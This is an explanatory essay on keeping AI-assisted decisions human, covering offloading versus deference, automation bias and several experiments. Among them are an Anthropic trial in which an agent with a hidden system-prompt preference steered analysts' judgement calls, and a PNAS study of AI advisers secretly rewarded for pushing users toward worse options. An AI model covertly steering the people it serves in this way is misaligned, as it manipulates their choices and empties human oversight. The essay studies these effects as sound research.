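# Keeping decisions human when using AI: how to set, apply and check limits on offloading and deferring

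## What it means to offload a decision and to defer to an output

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score or recommend often promise that people will still make the decisions. Some have little choice but to do so. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who develops AI tools for government, writes that the legal instructions for the job include ensuring that "decision making is not delegated" to AI. An organisation that makes this promise commits both to not handing a decision to the AI and to not letting the AI's output settle a decision that a person formally makes. It can keep either commitment while breaking the other.

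A hypothetical charitable foundation receives 400 applications and can fund 10. An AI system ranks all 400, then staff read the top 40 and choose 10 of them. The foundation's website says that staff make every funding decision.

The website is wrong about the 360 applicants below the cut. The system ranked them, the procedure rejected everyone ranked below 40, and no member of staff opened their files or considered whether any of them deserved money. The problem is harder to see among the top 40, because staff do read those files and a named person signs each award. But if staff fund numbers 1 to 10 every year, whatever the files contain, the ranking determines who gets the awards, even though a person formally makes them.

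The 360 rejections are a case of offloading a decision, which means having an AI system make it instead of a person. The awards are a case of deferring to an output, which means keeping the formal right to decide but letting the AI's answer replace one's own assessment. The foundation presumably meant to take advice, which means treating the AI's output as one piece of evidence and weighing it with the rest.

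A diagram of the process can show offloading. The handbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and by that division the 360 files went from recommendation to execution with no decision in between. Deferring doesn't show up in a diagram because the steps stay the same. The same reader, with the same files and the same form to sign, may weigh the ranking in the morning and simply go along with it by late afternoon.

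Two questions sort the cases: who formally decides, and whose assessment settles the result.

| | A person's assessment settles the result | The AI's assessment settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| **A person formally decides the case** | Taking advice: staff weigh the ranking with what they find in the 40 files, then choose 10 | Deferring: staff sign for whichever 10 rank highest |
| **No person formally decides the case** | Applying a person's rule: software rejects applicants from outside the region that the board chose | Offloading: 360 applications go from ranking to rejection unread |

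The bottom-left cell, which is easy to overlook, covers decisions that people make and software only carries out. When the board restricts grants to one region and software filters by postcode, no person looks at the individual case, but people still made the choice. That holds as long as the rule leaves nothing to interpret. With a rule like "reject weak proposals", someone or something must still judge which proposals are weak. benjosaur's essay draws the same distinction between steps like forwarding a certain report by email, which has only one correct outcome, and steps like summarising, where several summaries can be correct and each has its own slant. Language models are attractive mostly for steps like summarising.

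So the table is better at classifying single steps than whole procedures. Benjosaur's example is a public consultation, in which a government asks for views on a policy and receives more replies than officials can read. If AI labels the themes in the replies, ministers still choose the policy, but the labels have already narrowed which policies look reasonable. The foundation would be in the same position if its staff read AI summaries of the 40 applications instead of the applications themselves. Staff could weigh the summaries carefully and still be relying on an assessment that was partly the system's.

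### Formal and real authority

In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with the right to approve every investment may still approve whatever the analyst proposes, because only the analyst knows the projects.

In their model, E is the probability that the manager learns enough to have a preference, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. An informed manager chooses the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing without information would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, although the manager keeps formal authority throughout. A ranking system always produces an answer, so for the foundation e is close to 1 and the share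 is about 1 − E. If staff form their own view on 10% of files, the ranking decides about 90% of them.

The model also explains why people drift into this without being lazy. Write B for the value of the best choice and α for the probability that the option the subordinate prefers is also the one the manager would have picked if informed. With e at 1, and leaving aside the cost of reading, the manager can expect

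E × B + (1 − E) × α × B.

If α is 0.9, a manager who reads nothing still gets 0.9B, and reading everything adds only 0.1B. If careful reading takes more effort than that gain is worth, she does better to sign without reading. As the system improves, she has less reason to check it, and more of the real authority passes to it.

Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps) in a November 2026 essay. According to Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Foss holds that an agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision". He also cautions that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This caution applies to the formula above as well. Aghion and Tirole had in mind employees who want something different from the boss, whereas in the foundation's case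 α falls short of 1 for reasons such as a badly worded criterion or past awards that are a poor guide to new ones.

Control over the options matters as much as control over the facts. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader gives the everyday example of a recruiter who approves a hire from an AI-generated shortlist after the system has already determined which candidates deserve attention and who comes first.

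Heil reports that, according to Foss, oversight needs three things. Reviewers need the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. They need effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve. They also need independence of judgement, which means considering alternatives rather than simply accepting the AI's framing. An organisation can supply expertise and authority by hiring and by rearranging the work. Independence is harder to secure, because careful work does not guarantee it. Foss writes that a reviewer who takes on the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence "may provide little independent scrutiny, even if the subsequent review is conscientious". Suppose the foundation's system ranks applications by the expected number of beneficiaries. Staff could check every number against the files, correct several,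 and never ask whether a hospice and a vaccination drive should be compared by headcount.

An approval is a nominal sign-off if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, or has them but does not use them. It may start as a real decision and become nominal over time. Arthur Sidney calls this kind of gradual transfer "authority drift" in the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026). For control to be meaningful, he argues, the responsible person must keep the capacity to intervene as systems and vendors change.

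### In, on and over the loop

Public commitments seldom mention authority and more often promise a "human in the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, reaches a result and acts on it. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) describes several positions a person can have relative to that cycle. Someone in the loop approves each action before it happens, while someone on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. A person before the loop shapes the data and the model, and a person outside the loop has no time to step in.

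"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2020 uses it for a supervisor who can take control when something goes wrong, which is close to what others call "on the loop". Elsewhere it tends to refer to senior people who choose the system's goals and limits and decide whether to use it. At the foundation, staff who approve each award are in the loop. If the system sent the letters itself while a manager watched and could stop the batch, the manager would be on the loop. The board that chose the ranking criteria is over the loop in the second sense.

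Each of these labels describes a person's position, which doesn't show how much judgement the person exercises, if any. Two members of staff can have the same approve button, and one may read each output before approving it while the other only clicks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. It notes that guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to "audit", "review" and "double-check", but the mechanisms they would need to do so are virtually absent. Saxton suspects that much of the phrase's recent popularity comes from the comfort it gives. He exempts machine learning, where the phrase has a concrete meaning: people label the training data, review the cases a model gets wrong, and sign off or correct outputs.

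It helps to ask what the person is there to do. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues on the roles people play when decisions are made with AI, including correcting errors, justifying results, bearing accountability and adding friction. A member of the foundation's staff who always defers still slows the process down and takes the blame if an award goes wrong, but doesn't correct any errors. An organisation that wanted only friction and accountability would not need that person to form a view.

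It is sometimes right to stay out of the loop. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of attack more reliably than a pilot can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, which Kahn (2025) quotes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the pilot "should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. The pilot remains responsible throughout. Pilots offload deliberately here, for a few seconds, in a task with a clear measure of success and a long record of testing. Few of those conditions hold for grant-making, but the case shows that offloading and deferring are not errors in themselves.

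### When agreement counts as deferring

Staff who fund the system's top ten may have deferred to its ranking, or they may have read all 40 files and found that the ranking was right. The awards are the same either way, so whether staff deferred depends on why they agreed with the ranking.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, in *Philosophy & Technology*) defines epistemic deference as treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own "simply because it comes from that agent". Someone who defers in this sense relies on the source of an answer rather than its content. Philosophers disagree about whether a sensible person should ever do this.

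Joseph Raz argued that a practical authority's ruling is meant to replace the reasons on which it rests, an idea he called pre-emption. In his standard example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and rules. If they then add the ruling to their original reasons and weigh everything again, they have missed the point of going to an arbitrator. Raz tied pre-emption to a condition that an authority is legitimate for someone who would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. On her view, if I have good grounds to think that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth on a question, the fact that they believe something replaces my own reasons on that question rather than adding to them.

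Jennifer Lackey rejects this view. She argues that an expert is an adviser, whose word is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, that the listener weighs with everything else. Her main objection is that when an authority goes badly wrong, a follower who has set aside all her own reasons has no way to recognise that the authority's claim is outrageous.

Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer working alone is right on 70, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 34 cases, and the system will be right in 27 of those. The reviewer will get 90 right answers if she always defers to the system, but only 70 if she follows her own view whenever they disagree. This is the main argument for pre-emption: weighing the system's output against one's own view lowers accuracy if one's own view wins whenever it feels strong. Now suppose the reviewer knows that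 the system has a weakness, such as misreading accounts in foreign currencies. She overrules it in only ten cases of that sort and is right in six, so she gains six right answers, loses four and finishes with 92. Lackey's adviser model therefore does better than pre-emption when people can tell which outputs to overrule, and experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Raz allowed that a directive might lose its force if it is clearly wrong, and he pointed out that people can spot a clear mistake without redoing the work. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, for example, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without adding them up again. Similarly, a staff member could follow the ranking as Raz describes and still stop at an application that appears in it twice.

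A person can be persuaded by an AI's advice without deferring to it. Suppose a reader at the foundation prefers application 7, then reads in the system's written assessment that the application's budget omits staff costs. She checks the budget, sees that it does, and switches to application 12. She has not deferred on either account, because she switched for a reason she could check herself and would still accept if she learned that the remark had come from an intern.

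It is harder to classify a person who reasonably trusts a system with a better record than her own. She has watched it for three years, knows that it spots failing projects more often than she does, and so follows it without reconstructing its reasoning. On Zagzebski's account, she has deferred and was right to. Lackey would describe the record as heavy evidence that she has properly weighed. The two descriptions agree in ordinary cases and differ only when she has specific evidence against an output. If that evidence still counts for something with her, she is taking advice, however rarely she departs from it. She is deferring if nothing in a file could change her mind, even though the system's good record makes that reasonable. An organisation that promises not to defer is therefore promising to give up some reasonable behaviour, and it should know this.

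Many decisions also produce no record on which a system could be shown to be better. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin note in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on overreliance usually assumes a ground truth, a correct answer against which to judge reliance. A judgement call has no ground truth, because the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. "Right on 90 of 100 cases" is a meaningful score for broken bones but means little for the choice between a good hospice and a good youth orchestra. The argument for pre-emption requires a source that is more likely to be right. Judgement calls usually don't meet that condition, so following the system on one amounts to adopting its priorities.

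Deferring to a machine may do harm over time, even when its advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. In the abstract of his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Thomas A. Smith accepts that such deference is often rational. He worries that sound acts of deference, repeated across a career, may erode the capacities on which meaningful control depends. Kant blamed intellectual dependence on a lack of courage, but Smith argues that here it grows out of decisions that were each correct, which limits what an organisation can achieve by telling its staff to think for themselves.

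### The counterfactual test

Reasons are hard to observe, so a test based on choices would be useful. The obvious candidate is to ask whether the person would have chosen differently if the AI's answer had been different but the evidence had been the same. If the foundation's staff would have funded application 12 had the system ranked it third, but rejected the same application had the system ranked it thirtieth, then the rank made the difference, not the file.

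Nobody can run both versions on one person and one file, since a reader who has already seen the application cannot see it fresh. With many people or many files, one can assign the AI's answer at random and compare the choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues did this by letting a coin flip set which of two defensible options each analyst's AI agent would favour. As benjosaur points out, different people reach different conclusions from the same material anyway, so one changed outcome does not prove that anyone lost control of the decision. Comparing groups gives better evidence because it can show a shift in the whole distribution of outcomes.

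The weakness of the test is that someone who was honestly persuaded can also fail it. An AI that recommends a different option usually gives different reasons, so changing its answer also changes the arguments the person hears. The reader who dropped application 7 over its missing staff costs did not defer, but she would fail the test because, if the system had recommended application 7, it might not have mentioned the budget and she might have funded it. The test measures influence, and deference is one kind of influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore leave open whether their participants "were persuaded or went along".

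If deferring means going along with an answer because of where it comes from, an experiment can test for it more directly by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others that did roughly this. Players in a trust game judged from a partner's past behaviour whether that partner would cooperate, then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Among players who had judged the partner very likely to defect, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate under the AI label. Under the expert label, the advice had no significant effect. Since only the label changed, better arguments cannot explain the difference between the AI and expert results.

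An organisation may still have reason to worry when an AI system persuades its staff, even if they don't defer to it. A judgement call by definition has a respectable case for more than one option. Suppose a good argument for the hospice would persuade a reader, and an equally good argument for the orchestra would too. She weighs the reasons in either case, but the result depends on which argument the system happened to produce. She has kept her judgement but lost much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A foundation can accept this if it cares only whether its staff think for themselves. If it cares where its priorities come from, the crude counterfactual test is the right one to use, because it doesn't separate persuasion from deference.

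### Automation bias

Deferring becomes a fault when people trust a system more than it deserves. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, at first in cockpits, as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount what contradicts it. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described it as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing", and distinguished two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In one of their simulations, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction and shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist shut down that engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot using autopilot does not notice a drift in altitude that the altimeter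 clearly shows.

Both errors can occur when the foundation's staff review the 40 applications. Staff commit an error of commission if they fund the second-ranked applicant even though its accounts show that it is insolvent. They commit an error of omission if the system raises no warning and they therefore fail to notice that two applications describe the same project under different names.

Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. Some think people rely on the automated cue to save the effort of looking for themselves, while others think people overrate the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues use this disagreement to separate two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the output without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach, as when a member of staff funds the insolvent applicant without opening its accounts. In strong automation bias,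 the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the member of staff reads and understands the accounts but still funds the applicant because it ranks second.

An anonymous reviewer of their paper questioned whether the strong form really exists. Someone who abandons her own view for the system's may simply lack confidence in it, and giving way to a better source is rational rather than biased. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. They give the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, while the AI scores the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but he follows its score because it has generally served him well. His low confidence does not excuse him,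 since he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

The example is convincing, but the laboratory evidence is a little less so. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists gave up their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. The switch improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias. But a pathologist who switched and was right may have reasoned exactly like one who switched and was wrong, so sorting them by outcome can classify the same behaviour in two different ways. The figures do support a claim about the group. The switches did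 more harm than good, so on these samples the pathologists gave way more often than the AI's accuracy justified. The trust game is stronger evidence that the strong form exists, because the players had stated their own contrary judgement and then acted against it.

The two forms are blameworthy for different reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence, because the person should have looked and could easily have done so, and in a high-stakes setting the failure exposed others to avoidable harm. In the strong form the person did look, and the fault is an unwarranted transfer of trust. In their view, this compromises the operator's autonomy and breaches a duty to exercise human judgement where the stakes are high. They accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify or could verify only in an unreasonably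 long time. The distinction affects which remedy the foundation needs. A rule that staff must open every file addresses negligence, but it does not stop a reader from opening the file, seeing the insolvency and deferring anyway.

Sometimes individuals do not deserve blame at all. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise proper to the role could recognise it with reasonable effort. They therefore do not apply the term to the reported cases in which Israeli military analysts approved AI-generated targets in Gaza after a few seconds' scrutiny each. They write that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths reflect wrongful use of the system and not a bias of its operators. The same reasoning covers the 360 unread applications. If the foundation's procedure never puts those files in front of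 anyone, missing a brilliant proposal at position 212 is not an oversight by the staff, since whoever designed the procedure had already offloaded the decision.

People also defer to systems that they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. They also cite research on American doctors, who can get a reputation as an "overprescriber" and even lose their licence if they prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. Neither group overrates the system, so this is not automation bias, and training in the system's limitations would change little. Smith's abstract mentions a cause of such behaviour, which is that an institution demands justification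 only from those who depart from a recommendation. A foundation can do this unintentionally by asking staff for a written explanation only when they pass over an application in the top ten.

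## How often people follow the AI: the experiments

Years of cockpit habit might explain why so many pilots in the 1998 simulation followed a faulty checklist. But Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) found the same kinds of error in 80 university students. The students had to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation and respond to certain readings. Some had a computer aid that announced these readings and recommended a response, while the others had only the gauges. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

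When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. Having the aid therefore made people miss events they would otherwise have noticed. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct reading. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, was therefore about 35%. The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the percentages would probably differ in a hospital or a ministry.

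Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, with a particular interest in software that advises doctors. Where they could pool results, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If doctors working alone err in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25. This increase isn't directly comparable with the students' 65%, because it counts only the errors that advice added rather than every wrong recommendation people followed. The review also linked the bias to heavy workload, difficult tasks, trust in the system and lack of experience.

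Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied the role of experience by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

When the AI suggested the correct grade, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. However, the very experienced group had only five members, and the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, which is much worse than a system a hospital would knowingly buy.

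### The Anthropic trial

All of these tasks have a right answer, but organisations that promise to keep decisions human often care most about judgement calls. Researchers cannot plant a wrong output when both options are defensible, so Herdagdelen and colleagues used a coin flip to assign an option to each person's agent, then counted how often people chose that option. Without any influence, they would choose it about half the time. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) states the assumption being tested, that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter.

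The participants were 50 professional analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. All could program in Python or R and had passed a causal inference test, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed though sensational Chinese account. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience. Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

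Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative sold its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to every farm or end it. The board would count the service as a success if productivity rose by roughly 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity.

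The analysts therefore had to make four methodological choices before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and 新智元 reports how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating cost | 92% |
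| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or large producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. With the threshold at 3% to 4%, a competent analyst could reach either recommendation without making a mistake.

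The agent's preference came from a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see. The agent had to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and defend it with the strongest argument the data supported. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

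Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. The researchers' main measure is how much difference the coin made. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% did when the agent favoured the other one, a gap of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If some choices follow the agent's preference and the rest come out the same regardless, the coin settled 72% of the choices. The analysts settled the other 28%, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

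KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, so it usually had no contrary view to overcome. The paper compares this with anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later estimates towards it. In 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

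But in 38 cases the analyst had stated a preference before the agent made its recommendation. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then recommended something different and in 6% of those where it recommended the same thing. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before asking the agent to build the model. The agent built it and recommended a different choice on two key decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recommendation", according to 新智元.

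The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Of the analysts whose agent favoured a roll-out, 54% recommended one, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. The registered estimate of this effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), which means that chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference. The usual cut-off is 5%. A trial with 50 people can easily miss an effect of 17 points, so this result does not rule out influence. The researchers suggest that once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation.

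However, the earlier choices had largely produced that estimate. Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips on methods to predict whether an analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect, but it fits the arithmetic of the task, in which the choice of yardstick could move the estimate across the decision threshold.

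The foundation's procedure has the same structure. If an AI system proposes how to count beneficiaries, whether to favour large charities and which regions to compare, staff could pick the ten winners entirely on their own and still reach a result that those proposals had mostly determined.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. But 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The recommendation felt more their own than the agent's to 52% of them, according to their ratings.

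Analysts who went along with the agent on all four decisions also reported about as much confidence as those who resisted at least once, averaging 71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. A manager would therefore learn little about who had deferred by asking the foundation's staff how much they had relied on the ranking or how confident they felt.

People are bad at reporting such influence even without AI. An essay in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and cited the neighbourhood and the property's features.

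In the Anthropic trial, the researchers concealed the coin flip, but the agent stated its preference and reasons openly, and the analysts could have rejected them. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, as quoted by 新智元, overstates the result when he calls it classic subliminal manipulation. Because the agent didn't trick the analysts, the result is more relevant to ordinary offices, where few systems are told to deceive their users but many recommend one option and argue only for that.

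### Weak points of the trial

The hidden instruction made the agent argue for one side more forcefully than an ordinary assistant might, and a milder agent would presumably have less influence than the 86% figure suggests. The researchers needed the instruction because an agent without one tends to favour the same options every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Without an assigned preference, their agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

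So ordinary users also face an agent with preferences, but they all face the same preferences. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that teams relying on one model could reach a false consensus. For example, ten foundations using the same software might reject the same unusual applicant and take their agreement as confirmation.

The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 of the 50 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing whichever measure gives the best result, so registering late offers less protection than usual. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which is large and appears in all four decisions, but more for a borderline result such as the one on the final recommendation.

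Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. A blind review found serious flaws of method or code in the work of 6 of them, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If both groups had the same underlying rate of flaws, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. But these 11 people chose to work without AI, and they may have differed from the others in skill, patience or familiarity with the tools. The group is also so small that its true rate of flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. It is plausible that the agent prevented errors, and nothing in the trial suggests that analysts should have refused its help. The agent may have both improved the code and taken over the judgement calls.

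The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming, whereas someone who had worked for the cooperative for ten years might have had firm opinions on yield per hectare. The trial also had no group advised by a human colleague who argued equally well for one side, so it cannot show that people defer to AI more than to an equally persuasive person.

It is harder to tell why the analysts agreed with the agent, because its arguments changed along with its preference. Analysts who repeated those arguments may have been persuaded by them, or they may have simply gone along with the recommendation and copied the arguments because the questionnaire required them to give reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some analysts only the recommendation and others only the arguments.

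There is also a more charitable explanation. If both options are defensible, an analyst may reasonably not care which one she uses and accept the agent's suggestion to save time, which would not make her submissive. This probably accounts for some of the 86%. But it does not explain well why some analysts dropped a preference they had already stated, and the choices mattered because they could reverse the recommendation. Turner describes the resulting danger as an analysis that looks sound but depends on judgement calls its author barely considered. Before he puts his name on an analysis, he expects to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under others.

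### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave AI advisers a secret goal of steering people towards a worse option, in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026. Following the AI was therefore a mistake, unlike in the Anthropic trial. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the 233 participants rated options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after a conversation with an adviser.

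Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. The worse options included a product that did not exist, a subscription that was hard to cancel and, in the emotional scenarios, avoidance or self-blame. Some participants talked to a neutral AI adviser. Others talked to one that was told in a hidden prompt that it would earn 100 points if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same goal and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

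The misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people preferred a bad option to begin with, a fivefold rise in the odds would bring the share to about 56%. The largest observed shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

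Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% said this of the two misaligned versions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. An organisation relying on a user survey could hardly have told the neutral adviser from the better-rated misaligned one in the emotional scenarios.

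Some participants suspected ulterior motives and said so without being asked. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money. The conversations also ran to at least ten turns with an adviser that had the user's personality profile, which is more persuasion than most people get from a ranked list. The experiment is better evidence of how far a system can move people's preferences than of how often this happens at work.

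### When only the label changes

Neither experiment can separate the effect of the advice itself from the effect of its coming from an AI. A study of Greek teachers, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, comes closer. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed more than 1,300 teachers the same piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the rest that an AI system had.

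Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from Megalokonomou's university, reports that teachers corrected overly harsh grades substantially less often when they believed the grades came from an AI, but corrected overly lenient grades at similar rates under both labels. The AI label widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%, which is a relative increase, not 22 more uncorrected grades in every hundred.

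As in the trust game, the label alone caused the difference. Megalokonomou interprets this to mean that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence but don't give it the same credit when it is lenient. The same habit at the foundation would hurt applicants the system had ranked too low. Staff might readily demote a weak application from third place but leave a strong one at thirty-fifth, assuming the system had found something wrong with it.

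Programmers may have a similar tendency. Saarland University (2025) reports a study in which they were less critical of code from an AI.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) also compared an algorithm with a human expert, but participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of their three experiments. The experiments took place in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants faced a personnel decision about teachers and saw a prediction from either the algorithm or the expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it.

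Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert, so the result would be the same whether people followed both often or both seldom. It therefore does not show that people ignored the algorithm. An organisation that wants its own staff's assessment to settle a case should worry about any adviser, human or not, whose advice regularly replaces that assessment.

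The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, although people sometimes cite the paper as proof that officials follow algorithms selectively.

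Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing of their experiment may explain the result. They tested the civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the civil servants had a recent reason to be careful about both algorithms and discrimination. This is plausible, but a single experiment conducted after the scandal cannot confirm it.

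### People who reject good advice

Other researchers have found the opposite problem, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. In one of their tasks, which was close to the foundation's, participants used business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. They could stake their payment on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which in some experiments meant their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

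The participants were quicker to reject the model for its errors than a person for larger ones, and this cost them money. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This could improve accuracy, but it complicates a promise that humans will make the decisions. A person who moves one application up two places may feel that the ranking is now hers and accept the rest of it more readily.

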